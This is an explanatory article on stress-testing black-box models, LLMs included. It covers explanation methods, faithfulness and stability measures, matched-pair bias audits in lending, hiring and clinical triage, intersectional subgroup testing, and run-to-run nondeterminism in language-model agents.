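# Stress-testing the explanations and decision sequences of black-box models across scenarios and population subgroups

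## What is being tested, and what would consistency mean?

Stress-testing a black-box model means choosing inputs, stating in advance whether the output should change between them, and checking whether it does. A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs a tester can observe but whose internal workings the tester cannot see or interpret. Examples include a bank's proprietary credit score and a large language model reached over the internet. Most audits of such models have examined decisions, such as who gets a loan or an interview. More recently, researchers have begun to test whether the explanations for decisions and the steps leading to them stay consistent when the circumstances or the person described change.

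A loan applicant earns 32,000 a year and owes 10,000. A tester submits the application twice, once as Emily Clark and once as Latoya Clark, with every other word the same. Two test cases that differ only in the cue under test, here the name, form a matched pair. The lender's model might approve Emily and deny Latoya. It might deny both but request extra payslips only from Latoya before doing so, in which case the steps differ. Or the decision and steps might match but the letters differ, with Emily's citing a debt that is 2,000 too high and Latoya's citing only "current requirements". Comparing approval rates would reveal a changed decision but not a difference in the steps or letters.

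### The explanations a tester meets

In this field, an explanation is any account of why a model decided as it did. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) separates local explanations, which cover a single decision, from global ones, which cover the model's whole logic. Looking inside the lender's model, which a real tester could not do, helps show how the common kinds work. Suppose the score starts at 20, gains 2 points for each thousand of income, loses 3 for each thousand of debt, and loses another 4 if income is below 35,000 and debt is above 9,000. The lender approves the loan if the score is at least 60. The applicant, with an income of 32,000 and debt of 10,000, scores 20 + 64 − 30 − 4 = 50, so the lender refuses.

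A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in the decision. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The share of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

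Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features without *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's output given only the features in *S*. The bracketed term is the change in output when feature *i* joins *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For the features outside *S*, SHAP averages the output over the values they might take. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the values of one typical applicant, who earns 40,000 and owes 8,000, instead of averaging.

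| Known about the applicant | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (typical applicant) | 40,000 | 8,000 | 76 |
| Income only | 32,000 | 8,000 | 60 |
| Debt only | 40,000 | 10,000 | 70 |
| Both | 32,000 | 10,000 | 50 |

Income lowers the score by 16 if it comes first and by 20 if it comes after debt, so its share is the average, −18. Debt lowers the score by 6 if it comes first and by 10 if it comes after income, so its share is −8. Together, the shares account for the full drop from 76 to 50. The order matters only because of the 4-point penalty, which applies only when income is low and debt is high, and the method splits it evenly between them. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive attribution meets three conditions they consider desirable, including that the shares sum to the output. The even split is still a convention that doesn't correspond to anything in the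 lender's rule.

The version with a single reference applicant is called baseline Shapley. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed using it to choose the reasons given in credit-denial letters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines that proposal.

Another approach is to fit a surrogate, a simple and readable model that imitates the black box. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which does this for one case at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs each through the black box, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a short linear formula to the results. Formally, it chooses the simple model *g* that minimises *L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)*, where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the black box *f* in a neighbourhood *π* and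 *Ω* penalises complexity. The result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For copies very near the loan applicant, another thousand of income adds 2 points. If the copies stretch past 35,000, where the penalty disappears, the fitted line makes the effect of income look larger. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a surrogate can be accurate near one case but wrong about the model as a whole. In one of their examples, LIME showed that a text classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy relied on words like "Posting" and "Host".

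A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations for people subject to automated decisions, using a loan as an example. For the applicant here, one counterfactual is "approved if income were 3,000 higher", since 20 + 70 − 30 = 60 and the penalty no longer applies. "Approved if debt were 2,000 lower" is also true. Which change is smaller depends on how one weighs a thousand of income against a thousand of debt. The paper suggests that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single closest one. Such explanations describe how the model responds and make no claim about cause and effect in the outside world.

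Language models can also give reasons in ordinary prose or pick them from a list, but no formula ties these reasons to the computation behind the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a fluent, persuasive reason may have had no part in the output, so a *plausible* reason is not necessarily a *faithful* one. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small language models real mortgage applications and varied only the neighbourhood. The applications contained no credit history, yet one model, adapted for finance, cited it in 52.6% of denials when Georgia applications kept their original majority-Black neighbourhoods and in 45.9% when the same applications were given mostly White ones.

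### Fidelity, faithfulness and stability

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, a surrogate model reproduces the black box's outputs. It is easy to measure and easy to overrate. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, imagine a model that approves members of one group above 6 on some measure and members of another above 5. A surrogate that ignores group membership settles near 5.5 if the groups are equal in size. It gets every case right outside the band between 5 and 6, so its fidelity may be high, yet the cut-off it reports is wrong for everybody. (With unequal groups the line drifts toward the majority's cut-off, one way fidelity can come to differ between subgroups.)

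An explanation is faithful if it names the features that influenced the decision. Suppose the lender's model had used postcode instead of income, in a city where the two are closely correlated. A surrogate built on income would reproduce nearly all of the model's decisions but name a feature the model never used. The tester can expose this by raising the income while keeping the postcode fixed, which would leave the decision unchanged. The same problem arises when people look for a protected trait in a list of attributions. As Dai and colleagues point out, a weight of zero on that trait does not show that the model ignores it, because the method may have attributed the trait's influence to a correlated feature.

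Two common measures of faithfulness give opposite results for the loan explanation "income". Comprehensiveness tests whether the output changes when the named feature is removed. Replacing the applicant's income with a typical one raises the score to 70, so "income" passes. Sufficiency tests whether the named feature alone is enough to produce the decision. With the applicant's income and a typical debt, the score is 60, which earns the loan, so "income" fails. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the measures test different readings of what an explanation asserts, and that the explanation's intended use must determine which reading applies. That seems right, and it means that a report of "faithful" is of little use unless the tester names the measure. Some papers use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness.

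One such use is in US credit law. A lender that refuses an applicant must state its principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A 2026 rule removed the regulation's effects test, which had let regulators object to a practice because of its unequal effects on different groups. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the rule kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected trait.

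An explanation is stable if it stays nearly the same when the explainer is rerun or the input changes trivially. One measure that Bodria and colleagues describe divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest such ratio among similar cases. A large ratio means that a small change in the input can change the explanation a lot. An explainer that picks at random between the loan's two counterfactuals is unstable, even though both are true of the model. A lender that sends "income too low" to everyone it refuses gives a perfectly stable explanation, but it is false for a high earner who was refused because of ruinous debts.

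### What a stress test checks

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a stress test as an attempt to falsify a "contract", an explicit statement of how a model should behave, using specially designed inputs. Some of the paper's tests compare performance across parts of the population. Others change the conditions under which the model works, or modify single cases and compare the outputs.

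A *scenario* here is the task, setting, wording and circumstances in which the model decides. For example, someone might apply for the same loan at a branch or online, in good times or in a recession. A *subgroup* is a part of the population defined by one or more attributes, such as women over 60. A *decision trajectory* is the ordered series of intermediate judgments and actions that leads to a final decision. Researchers can record this series for software agents, which look things up and act through other programs. *Counsel* (2026) defines a trajectory as all the ordered steps that the agent and its environment generate during a task. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an agent's trace as a sequence of tool calls, each with a tool name and its settings, followed by a final reply. Under this second definition, two loan agents that call the same tools in the same order still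 have different traces if one requests three months of payslips and the other requests twelve.

The contract can require the output to stay the same or to change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) call these invariance tests and directional expectation tests. They ran both on commercial services that rate the sentiment of text. In one service, as it stood in late 2019, swapping one person's name for another changed the result in 15.1% of cases. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" to a message made its rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. Neither test needs a correct answer, because each only compares two outputs.

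For the loan, changing the applicant's name is an invariance test and raising the debt is a directional test. A tester needs both kinds, because a model that refuses every applicant passes every invariance test. Explanations can also be tested for direction. When the debt rises from 10,000 to 14,000, the score falls from 50 to 38, debt's SHAP value goes from −8 to −20, and income's stays at −18. Debt should now be the main reason, so a letter that still listed income first would fail the test.

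### Alike in what respect?

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, put the invariance requirement for explanations into one line, given here in simpler notation:

$$\Pr(E\in K\mid R=r,\ A=a)\;=\;\Pr(E\in K\mid R=r,\ A=b)$$

*E* is the explanation a person receives. *A* is a protected attribute such as sex or race, and *a* and *b* are two of its values. *R* holds the task-relevant features, and the vertical bar means that only people with the same values *r* of those features are compared. *K* is any set of explanations, such as all letters that put debt first. The condition is that among people alike in task-relevant features, the distribution of explanations should not depend on the protected attribute. If 70% of the men who earn 32,000 and owe 10,000 get a letter that puts debt first, then 70% of the women with the same income and debt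 should too. Two people with the same profile may still receive different letters. The equality has to hold for every relevant profile separately, so an excess among low earners cannot cancel a shortfall among high earners.

A matched pair like Emily and Latoya approximates this comparison by changing only the cue. It can reveal a violation, but Popoola and Sheppard argue that no outside test can certify fair reasoning. The condition also does not require explanations to be good, since a lender that sends every applicant the same meaningless sentence satisfies it.

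The result of the test depends almost entirely on which features are put in *R*, the list of relevant features, and the mathematics is the same whichever are chosen. Sex is relevant to a diagnosis of abdominal pain because pregnancy is a possible cause for some patients and not for others, and a model that explained both sexes' cases identically would be a bad one. If sex is in *R*, the condition compares women only with women, so it no longer forbids any difference between the sexes. In a loan decision, sex belongs in *A*, and the same difference counts as a violation. Postcode is harder to classify, because treating it as relevant removes from the test any disparity that follows neighbourhood segregation, while treating it as a stand-in for race counts that disparity against the lender.

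In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) treat a feature as relevant to lending if it reflects ability to repay, fair-lending rules permit it, and it is not a strong proxy for a protected attribute. They exclude residential postcode because it is such a proxy. Applying these criteria still takes judgment. For a German credit dataset, their list of relevant features includes age and number of dependants, and a critic could fairly ask whether number of dependants measures creditworthiness or reflects family roles. An audit that doesn't state which features it treats as relevant omits the part most open to dispute.

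### Why equal decisions do not imply equal reasons

A model can reach the same decision for different reasons. It could refuse two applicants with the same finances, one for income and the other for neighbourhood, and the approval figures would not show the difference. Popoola and Sheppard call this "hidden bias". On the German data, they found it affected about 90% of people under each of three methods meant to make outcomes fairer. They matched each person with a similar real person of the other sex, so some of the difference in reasoning may reflect differences between the people. They also compared attributions computed from the model's internals, so this was not a black-box test. The three models were poor at ranking borrowers, and one was barely better than chance. The 90% figure shows that hidden bias can occur on a large scale, but it is weak evidence of how common it is among working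 lenders.

Written reasons can differ in the same way. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) opens with an example in which a system rejects two equally qualified job candidates. One receives an explanation that identifies a specific gap to address, while the other receives a single curt sentence.

The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues found the pattern from the models' outputs alone, using 8,373 pairs built from real applications. Each pair presented the same application twice, once with its original neighbourhood, where Black, Hispanic or Asian residents were concentrated, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The language model Mistral-7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate, but when it refused both, its reasons differed. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave 3.47 reasons on average,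 against 2.56 for the White version, and chose "Other", which gives an applicant nothing specific to fix or dispute, in 51.3% of cases against 7.7%. Comparing only Mistral's refusal rates would have missed these differences. The models were small, and the applications lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood.

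## How are test cases built, and which subgroups do they cover?

The mortgage audit changed only the neighbourhood in each application and compared the two results. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive test. They also describe stratified tests, which split results by subgroup, and shifted tests, which give the model data unlike its training data. To try all three, they trained several models many times each, changing little except the random numbers that start the training.

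The stratified test compared the accuracy of ten trained versions of a model that names skin conditions from photographs, across skin types. The versions varied more within some skin types than they did overall. Small samples could explain most of that extra variation, though probably not for type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, which had 798 images (p = 0.03 in an exploratory analysis). The shifted test used ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and included photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions differed more from one another on the new camera's images than on the standard test images.

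The contrastive test used sets of sentences such as "a doctor is walking", "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". The model scored how similar two sentences were, and the researchers checked whether it rated "doctor" closer to "man" or to "woman". They did this for many professions and compared the differences in similarity scores with the real share of women in each. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions of the model, although all of them did the main task about equally well. Finding no bias in one version is therefore weak evidence about another version trained the same way.

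A stratified test needs enough real cases from every group, and usually a correct answer for each case. The groups may also differ in ways unrelated to the attribute under study. A contrastive test avoids these problems by comparing a case with an altered copy of itself, but it can detect only the influence of what the tester alters.

### The matched pair, from job ads to language models

Researchers have long used the contrastive test to study discrimination. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran an experiment on employers in Boston and Chicago. They took real CVs from two job sites, removed the names and contact details, and sorted the CVs into higher and lower quality. To avoid impersonating anyone, they replaced the schools and employers on Boston CVs with Chicago ones, and vice versa.

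The researchers then used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to pick first names that were far more common among White babies than Black babies, or the reverse. They also asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each name. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records but which many people did not perceive as African-American.

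Researchers answered most job ads with four CVs, two stronger and two weaker, and a random draw gave one CV in each pair an African-American-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 CVs with White-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American-sounding names.

They also counted results by employer. In 88% of ads, employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because they called nobody back. Employers favoured the White-sounding names in 8.4% of ads and the African-American-sounding names in 3.5%. The evidence of discrimination is the imbalance between these two figures, since their sum shows only that treatment differed in about 12% of ads.

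The four CVs sent to each ad described different careers, because an employer who received one CV under two names would have noticed. They were therefore not strictly matched pairs, and only the random draw made the groups alike on average. With a language model, a tester can create strictly matched pairs by submitting the same text twice and changing only the name, as long as each query starts a fresh session so that the model has no record of the earlier one.

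Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, matched their cases even more closely. They presented each patient under eight identities, four races by two sexes, and compared each with a White man on the same case and the same sampling seed. The seed is the number that starts the random draw a model uses to pick its next word. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, used sets of six instead of pairs. Each set presented one synthetic job candidate, loan applicant or patient under names that signalled a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

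### What a cue brings with it

A name is a convenient cue for race because it fits into almost any document without changing the facts, but it signals more than race. Bertrand and Mullainathan worried that employers might be reacting to social class. They compared callback rates for individual first names with the education of mothers who chose those names, and found little relationship. A better address also did not help applicants with African-American-sounding names more than those with White-sounding names, as it might have if employers were inferring poverty from the name.

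That is decent evidence about employers in 2001 and 2002, but it does not carry over to language models. Morla and colleagues tested what models infer from the names used in their study. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and the social status they inferred tracked race. Names also differ in familiarity. The researchers conclude that any gap they measure is a response to race, status and familiarity together. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) adds cultural and institutional associations, such as a surname that a model links to an elite university.

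 The same paper still counts names as unusually useful for audits, because they make matched designs possible.

Using several names per group prevents the effect of one odd name from being mistaken for a group effect, but it does not remove an association that all the names share. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which used five name pairs for each combination of race and gender, also notes that a small gap may mean that the model treats the groups alike, or only that it barely registered the names.

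When a test case states a patient's race, the model doesn't have to infer it from a name. But developers train models to respond carefully to protected attributes, so Young and Matthews suspected that a label such as "Black woman" might make a model more cautious than a name would. They ran the same pain cases both ways on four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No difference between groups remained significant after statistical correction with either cue, so the test found no bias that appeared only with names. The test was not very sensitive, however. It used two names per group, and it could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

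Dialect is a less direct marker that changes the wording of the whole message. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) points out that a human auditor can easily spot a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily" on identical text, but may miss an effect of dialect. Neighbourhood, the marker in the mortgage audit, also reflects local incomes and house prices unless the tester matches on them.

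The way a test case signals race can change the conclusion about bias. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) put 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models. They signalled race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or outright statement, and measured how far each cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue. Black and White versions of the same cue moved the answers in nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of about 0.98. The correlation between different cues for the same race was much lower, at about 0.66. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested that the model favoured Black users and others suggested the opposite.

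The 0.98 correlation may be partly due to an added line stating the user's name, rather than to identity. Both the Black and White versions of a name cue include this line, but the comparison text doesn't, so any effect of the line itself would appear in both versions and raise the correlation.

### Did the phrase or its content move the result?

Testers address this problem with control arms, extra versions of a case that leave the protected attribute unchanged. The simplest is an identical rerun. It measures the instability floor, which is how often the model changes its decision when the input stays the same. A placebo control changes an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the applicant's folder, to show how much any edit of that size affects the model's decision.

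A rare word is a useful control when the cue is a name. "Lakisha" may be less common than "Emily" in the text a model learned from, so the model might react to the name's rarity rather than to race. The tester can try an equally rare White-sounding name, or put a rare but neutral word elsewhere in the document. If either shifts the decision as much as "Lakisha" does, the cause may be rarity rather than race. Morla and colleagues used a similar control to test whether asking a model to reason changes its decisions. They included an instruction of the same length that did not ask for reasoning.

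In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) audited emergency triage without using a placebo. They asked ten open-weight models to rate children's cases on the five-level Emergency Severity Index, first with no background information and then with one added phrase, such as "Language: Requires interpreter at triage". They instructed the models to ignore such information.

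Most models in the audit gave the same rating on all five runs, and the researchers excluded one that did so in under 4% of cases. They also added facts that should change the rating. When an added phrase said the child was having a seizure, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, raised the urgency in 86% of cases. Random variation and a failure to process the added text are therefore poor explanations for that model's results, which are given below as numbers of cases out of 352.

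| Phrase added | Became less urgent | Became more urgent | Changed at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 50 | 17 | 67 |
| Needs an interpreter | 31 | 60 | 91 |
| White | 31 | 25 | 56 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 37 | 30 | 67 |
| Stable housing | 64 | 2 | 66 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 9 | 55 | 64 |

Much of the change in ratings seems to come from adding any line of background. Calling a child Black changed 67 ratings (fourth row), but calling a child White changed 56, and noting that a child spoke English changed 67. The totals show only that the Black and White labels led to different ratings in at least 11 cases. The number could be higher, because the two labels may not have changed the same children's ratings.

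For housing, by contrast, the content of the phrase mattered. Stable housing nearly always lowered the urgency and unstable housing nearly always raised it. A comparison of totals would miss this, because the two phrases changed almost the same number of ratings. At least 55 children must have received different ratings under the two phrases. For language, the minimum is 43, because 60 cases became more urgent with an interpreter and only 17 did with English.

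The answer differs by attribute, and the baseline with no phrase is the wrong comparison for finding it, because adding any line could change the rating. Comparing "Black" directly with "White" in each case would cancel that effect, but it would not show whether one label, the other or both moved the rating. "English-speaking" is not a true placebo either, since it may suggest that the child's history is complete and reliable. A line such as "Waiting-room chair: blue" would be closer to one.

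### Too many subgroups, too few people

Once the cases are ready, the tester chooses which groups to compare. Testers usually start by checking race and sex separately, which can miss the worst failure. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and a model that approves only Black men and White women. Separate checks would show no disparity, because the model approves half of each race and half of each sex.

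| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model passes separate checks by race and by sex, although it refuses every Black woman and every White man. The authors call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after drawing electoral districts to suit one party. It can happen without intent, and they found milder versions after applying standard methods to real data.

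Testing every combination of attribute values is difficult because the number of combinations multiplies quickly. Five attributes with three values each make 3⁵ = 243 cells. If a dataset of 10,000 people were spread evenly, each cell would have about 41 people. With 41 people and a true approval rate of 50%, chance alone can move the observed rate 15 points either way. Real populations are not spread evenly, so some cells have far fewer people. If the rarest value of each attribute covers a tenth of the population and the attributes are independent, the expected number of people with all five rarest values is 0.1.

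At the usual 5% significance level, 243 tests of a perfectly fair model produce about 12 false alarms. A tester who reports only the worst-looking cell will therefore nearly always report an apparent problem, even if the model is fair.

The strictest common correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each cell then needs a p-value below about 0.02%, so a cell of 41 people would be flagged only if its approval rate were about 29 points away from 50%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*-th with *k*/243 of 5%, and flags every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. This allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the flagged cells. Young and Matthews used a correction of this type in their larger study, and none of its 1,386 comparisons remained significant.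 Without a correction, about 69 false alarms would have been expected at the 5% level if no real differences existed.

Kearns and colleagues propose searching for the worst subgroup instead of testing every subgroup. The auditor trains a simple model to predict the decisions from protected attributes alone. In the example above, neither race nor sex alone predicts the decisions, but the two together predict every decision, and the prediction rule identifies the groups that the original model mistreats. They prove that finding the worst subgroup is as hard as a learning problem for which no fast method always works, but ordinary learning methods often do well enough in practice.

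A search for unfairly treated groups must limit which groups it considers. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misjudged. Without a limit, the search would always find that group. They therefore search only groups that a simple rule can describe. A careful tester would also use new data to check any group the search finds.

Their measure of unfairness multiplies the group's share of the population by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate:

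$$\text{violation}(g)=\Pr(\text{person in } g)\times\big|\Pr(\text{yes})-\Pr(\text{yes}\mid g)\big|$$

For Black women in the example, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Weighting by group size keeps the search from flagging noise in tiny groups, but it also gives severe disparities in those groups low scores, so an auditor who cares about small minorities needs a second measure. For example, if a model approves half of all applicants but refuses everyone in a subgroup of 41 people out of 10,000, the violation is 0.0041 × 0.5, or about 0.002. A gap of half a percentage point affecting half the population scores slightly higher, at 0.0025.

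Pooling keeps the small cells and borrows information from the rest of the data. Popoola and Sheppard describe a measure of unequal explanations that uses one such technique, called empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and gives extra weight to the worst-off groups. The basic idea fits in one line:

$$\text{pooled rate}=w\times\text{cell rate}+(1-w)\times\text{overall rate},\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+k}$$

Here *n* is the number of people in the cell, and *k* is determined from the data. It is small when cells truly differ and large when they differ mostly by chance. If *k* is 41, a cell of 41 people with a 30% approval rate gets a pooled rate of 40% when the population's rate is 50%. Pooling prevents many false alarms, but in this example it would also make a real injustice to the group look half as bad as it was, so the raw rate and the cell size belong in the report too.

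In most language-model audits, testers write the cases themselves, so they can put as many as they need in every cell. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took existing test items that mention one attribute and added others, for example changing "female employee" to "older female employee". They made 479,066 items this way and ran them on ten models. In tasks with a correct answer, the additions turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, so a model's overall accuracy could stay nearly the same while many individual answers changed. As in the triage problem, though, an answer may change because a word was added, whatever the word means. A sensible placebo would be to add a word that shouldn't affect the answer, as in "left-handed female employee".

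### A hiring tool that passes on average

An average over scenarios can also hide differences between subgroups of people. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a study led from Stanford, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained 4.2 million real job applications. A single vendor, pymetrics, had screened them for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, a model compares their play with that of current employees and either recommends them or does not.

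The usual measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. US federal guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact if the gap is also statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the same ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Checking the combinations would expose the gerrymandered model in the example above. But when a vendor supplies data from many employers, the city's worked example appears to merge the data into one calculation, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Under federal guidelines, by contrast, each job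 is assessed separately.

The researchers analysed the 772 positions with enough applicants who had stated their race and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 of them (17.6%). After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 82 (10.6%) remained. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants was 15%. Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. Computing and mathematical jobs together had a ratio of 0.81 for Black applicants, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions in that group fell below it.

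In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports an example from co-author Sarah Bana, in which a tool might over-select a group for warehouse jobs and under-select it for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each type of job. The tool recommends 60 Black and 40 White applicants for the warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance. Each group gets 100 recommendations from 200 applications, so the overall ratio of selection rates is a perfect 1.0, although the ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.67. The real data were less symmetrical. Black applicants had a lower rate overall, and almost no positions showed adverse impact against White applicants.

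Only about 40% of applicants in the study stated their race, and the researchers could not measure how well anyone would have done the job. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. Because the study compares different people, it also cannot show that race itself affected any decision.

A matched-pair test would have done no better here. The pymetrics models score game play and never receive a name, so changing an applicant's name from Emily to Lakisha would not change the result for any of the 1,746 positions, and every model would pass, including those that recommend far fewer Black applicants.

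The researchers could, however, hold the person fixed and change the job. They asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models and got results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each person. Real applicants try far fewer jobs, and among those who had applied to ten positions, 4% had received no recommendation, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

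## How can a group difference be told from the model's own randomness?

A matched pair can show that a name changed a decision only if the model gives the same answer each time it sees the same input, and many language models don't. Aljohani and colleagues excluded an unstable model from their triage audit whose ratings of the same child differed by 1.52 levels on average between runs. Such a model will often give Emily and Latoya different answers even if the name has no effect.

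### Same text, different answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the program running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the output should in theory never vary, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes. For example, if a loan model gives "approve" a probability of 40% and "deny" 60%, and the program draws at those odds, the applicant gets the loan in about four runs out of ten. At temperature zero the answer is always "deny".

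Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the probabilities can still vary slightly between runs. Computers round after each step of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100, while adding the two 0.4s first and then 100 gives 101. If the order never changed, the result would be the same every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that this can change which token ranks first when the two leading tokens are nearly tied.

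Token probabilities vary only slightly between identical runs. In tests of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the top token's probability typically varied by 0.002 to 0.005 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and by less than 0.001 in a format that keeps more digits. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found significant variation for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none near 0 or 1. Close decisions are therefore the most likely to change between runs. Morla and colleagues sent one model three identical requests at temperature zero and got two different actions.

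The hardware can also affect a model's decisions. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the model, the records and the cut-off fixed and changed only the arithmetic. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, none of a small language model's 204,204 decisions changed on three different chips. A faster setting that rounds more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on another. Of the people affected on at least one of these two chips, only 38% were affected on both. No fairness verdict changed in the planned tests of this setting.

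Heavier compression changed some verdicts. An 8-bit version of a larger model selected 54% of people, while the 32-bit version selected 45%. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417, so the 8-bit version met a limit of 0.05 that the 32-bit version had failed. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version failed too. Every verdict that changed at the original cut-offs had been close enough to its limit for sampling error to explain either result, so this is mainly a warning about audits with results near the limit.

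### How often a clinical agent disagrees with itself

A tester who cannot remove the variation can measure it. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in a clinical agent using FairMedAgent, a test program they built. The agent handles each invented patient in six stages. It assigns an urgency level and orders tests, and the program returns fixed results that do not depend on the patient's race, sex or insurance. The agent then decides on admission and intensive care, chooses pain relief and flags any need for caution with controlled drugs, and documents the case, including any referral. Five of the stages call the model. Each stage's instructions include earlier actions, so a change in the urgency level can carry through to the end.

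The researchers ran each of 16 cases ten times with identical wording. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and they compared six yes-or-no actions in each pair, which gives 16 × 6 × 45 = 4,320 comparisons. The action differed in 374 of them, or 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%). This rate is the agent's instability floor, and it varied eightfold between actions.

| Action | Pairs of identical runs that disagreed |
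|---|---|
| Escalate to intensive care | 2.2% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% |
| Refer the patient | 7.5% |
| Rate as highly urgent | 7.6% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% |
| Advise caution with controlled drugs | 17.9% |

The last figure may partly reflect a vague question, because the instructions gave no criteria for when caution was warranted. Sixteen cases are too few to establish the order of the middle rows, and an earlier attempt with four cases had put the overall floor at 13.6%. All the disagreement came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and action. In the other 75, the agent did the same thing all ten times.

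These figures come from a service that identified itself as Claude Haiku 4.5, whose sampling settings the researchers could not see. Five other models had floors between 2.5% and 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, had floors at opposite ends of that range, and neither vendor nor hosting predicted the other models' floors. A tester can't rely on a floor measured for another model or another action.

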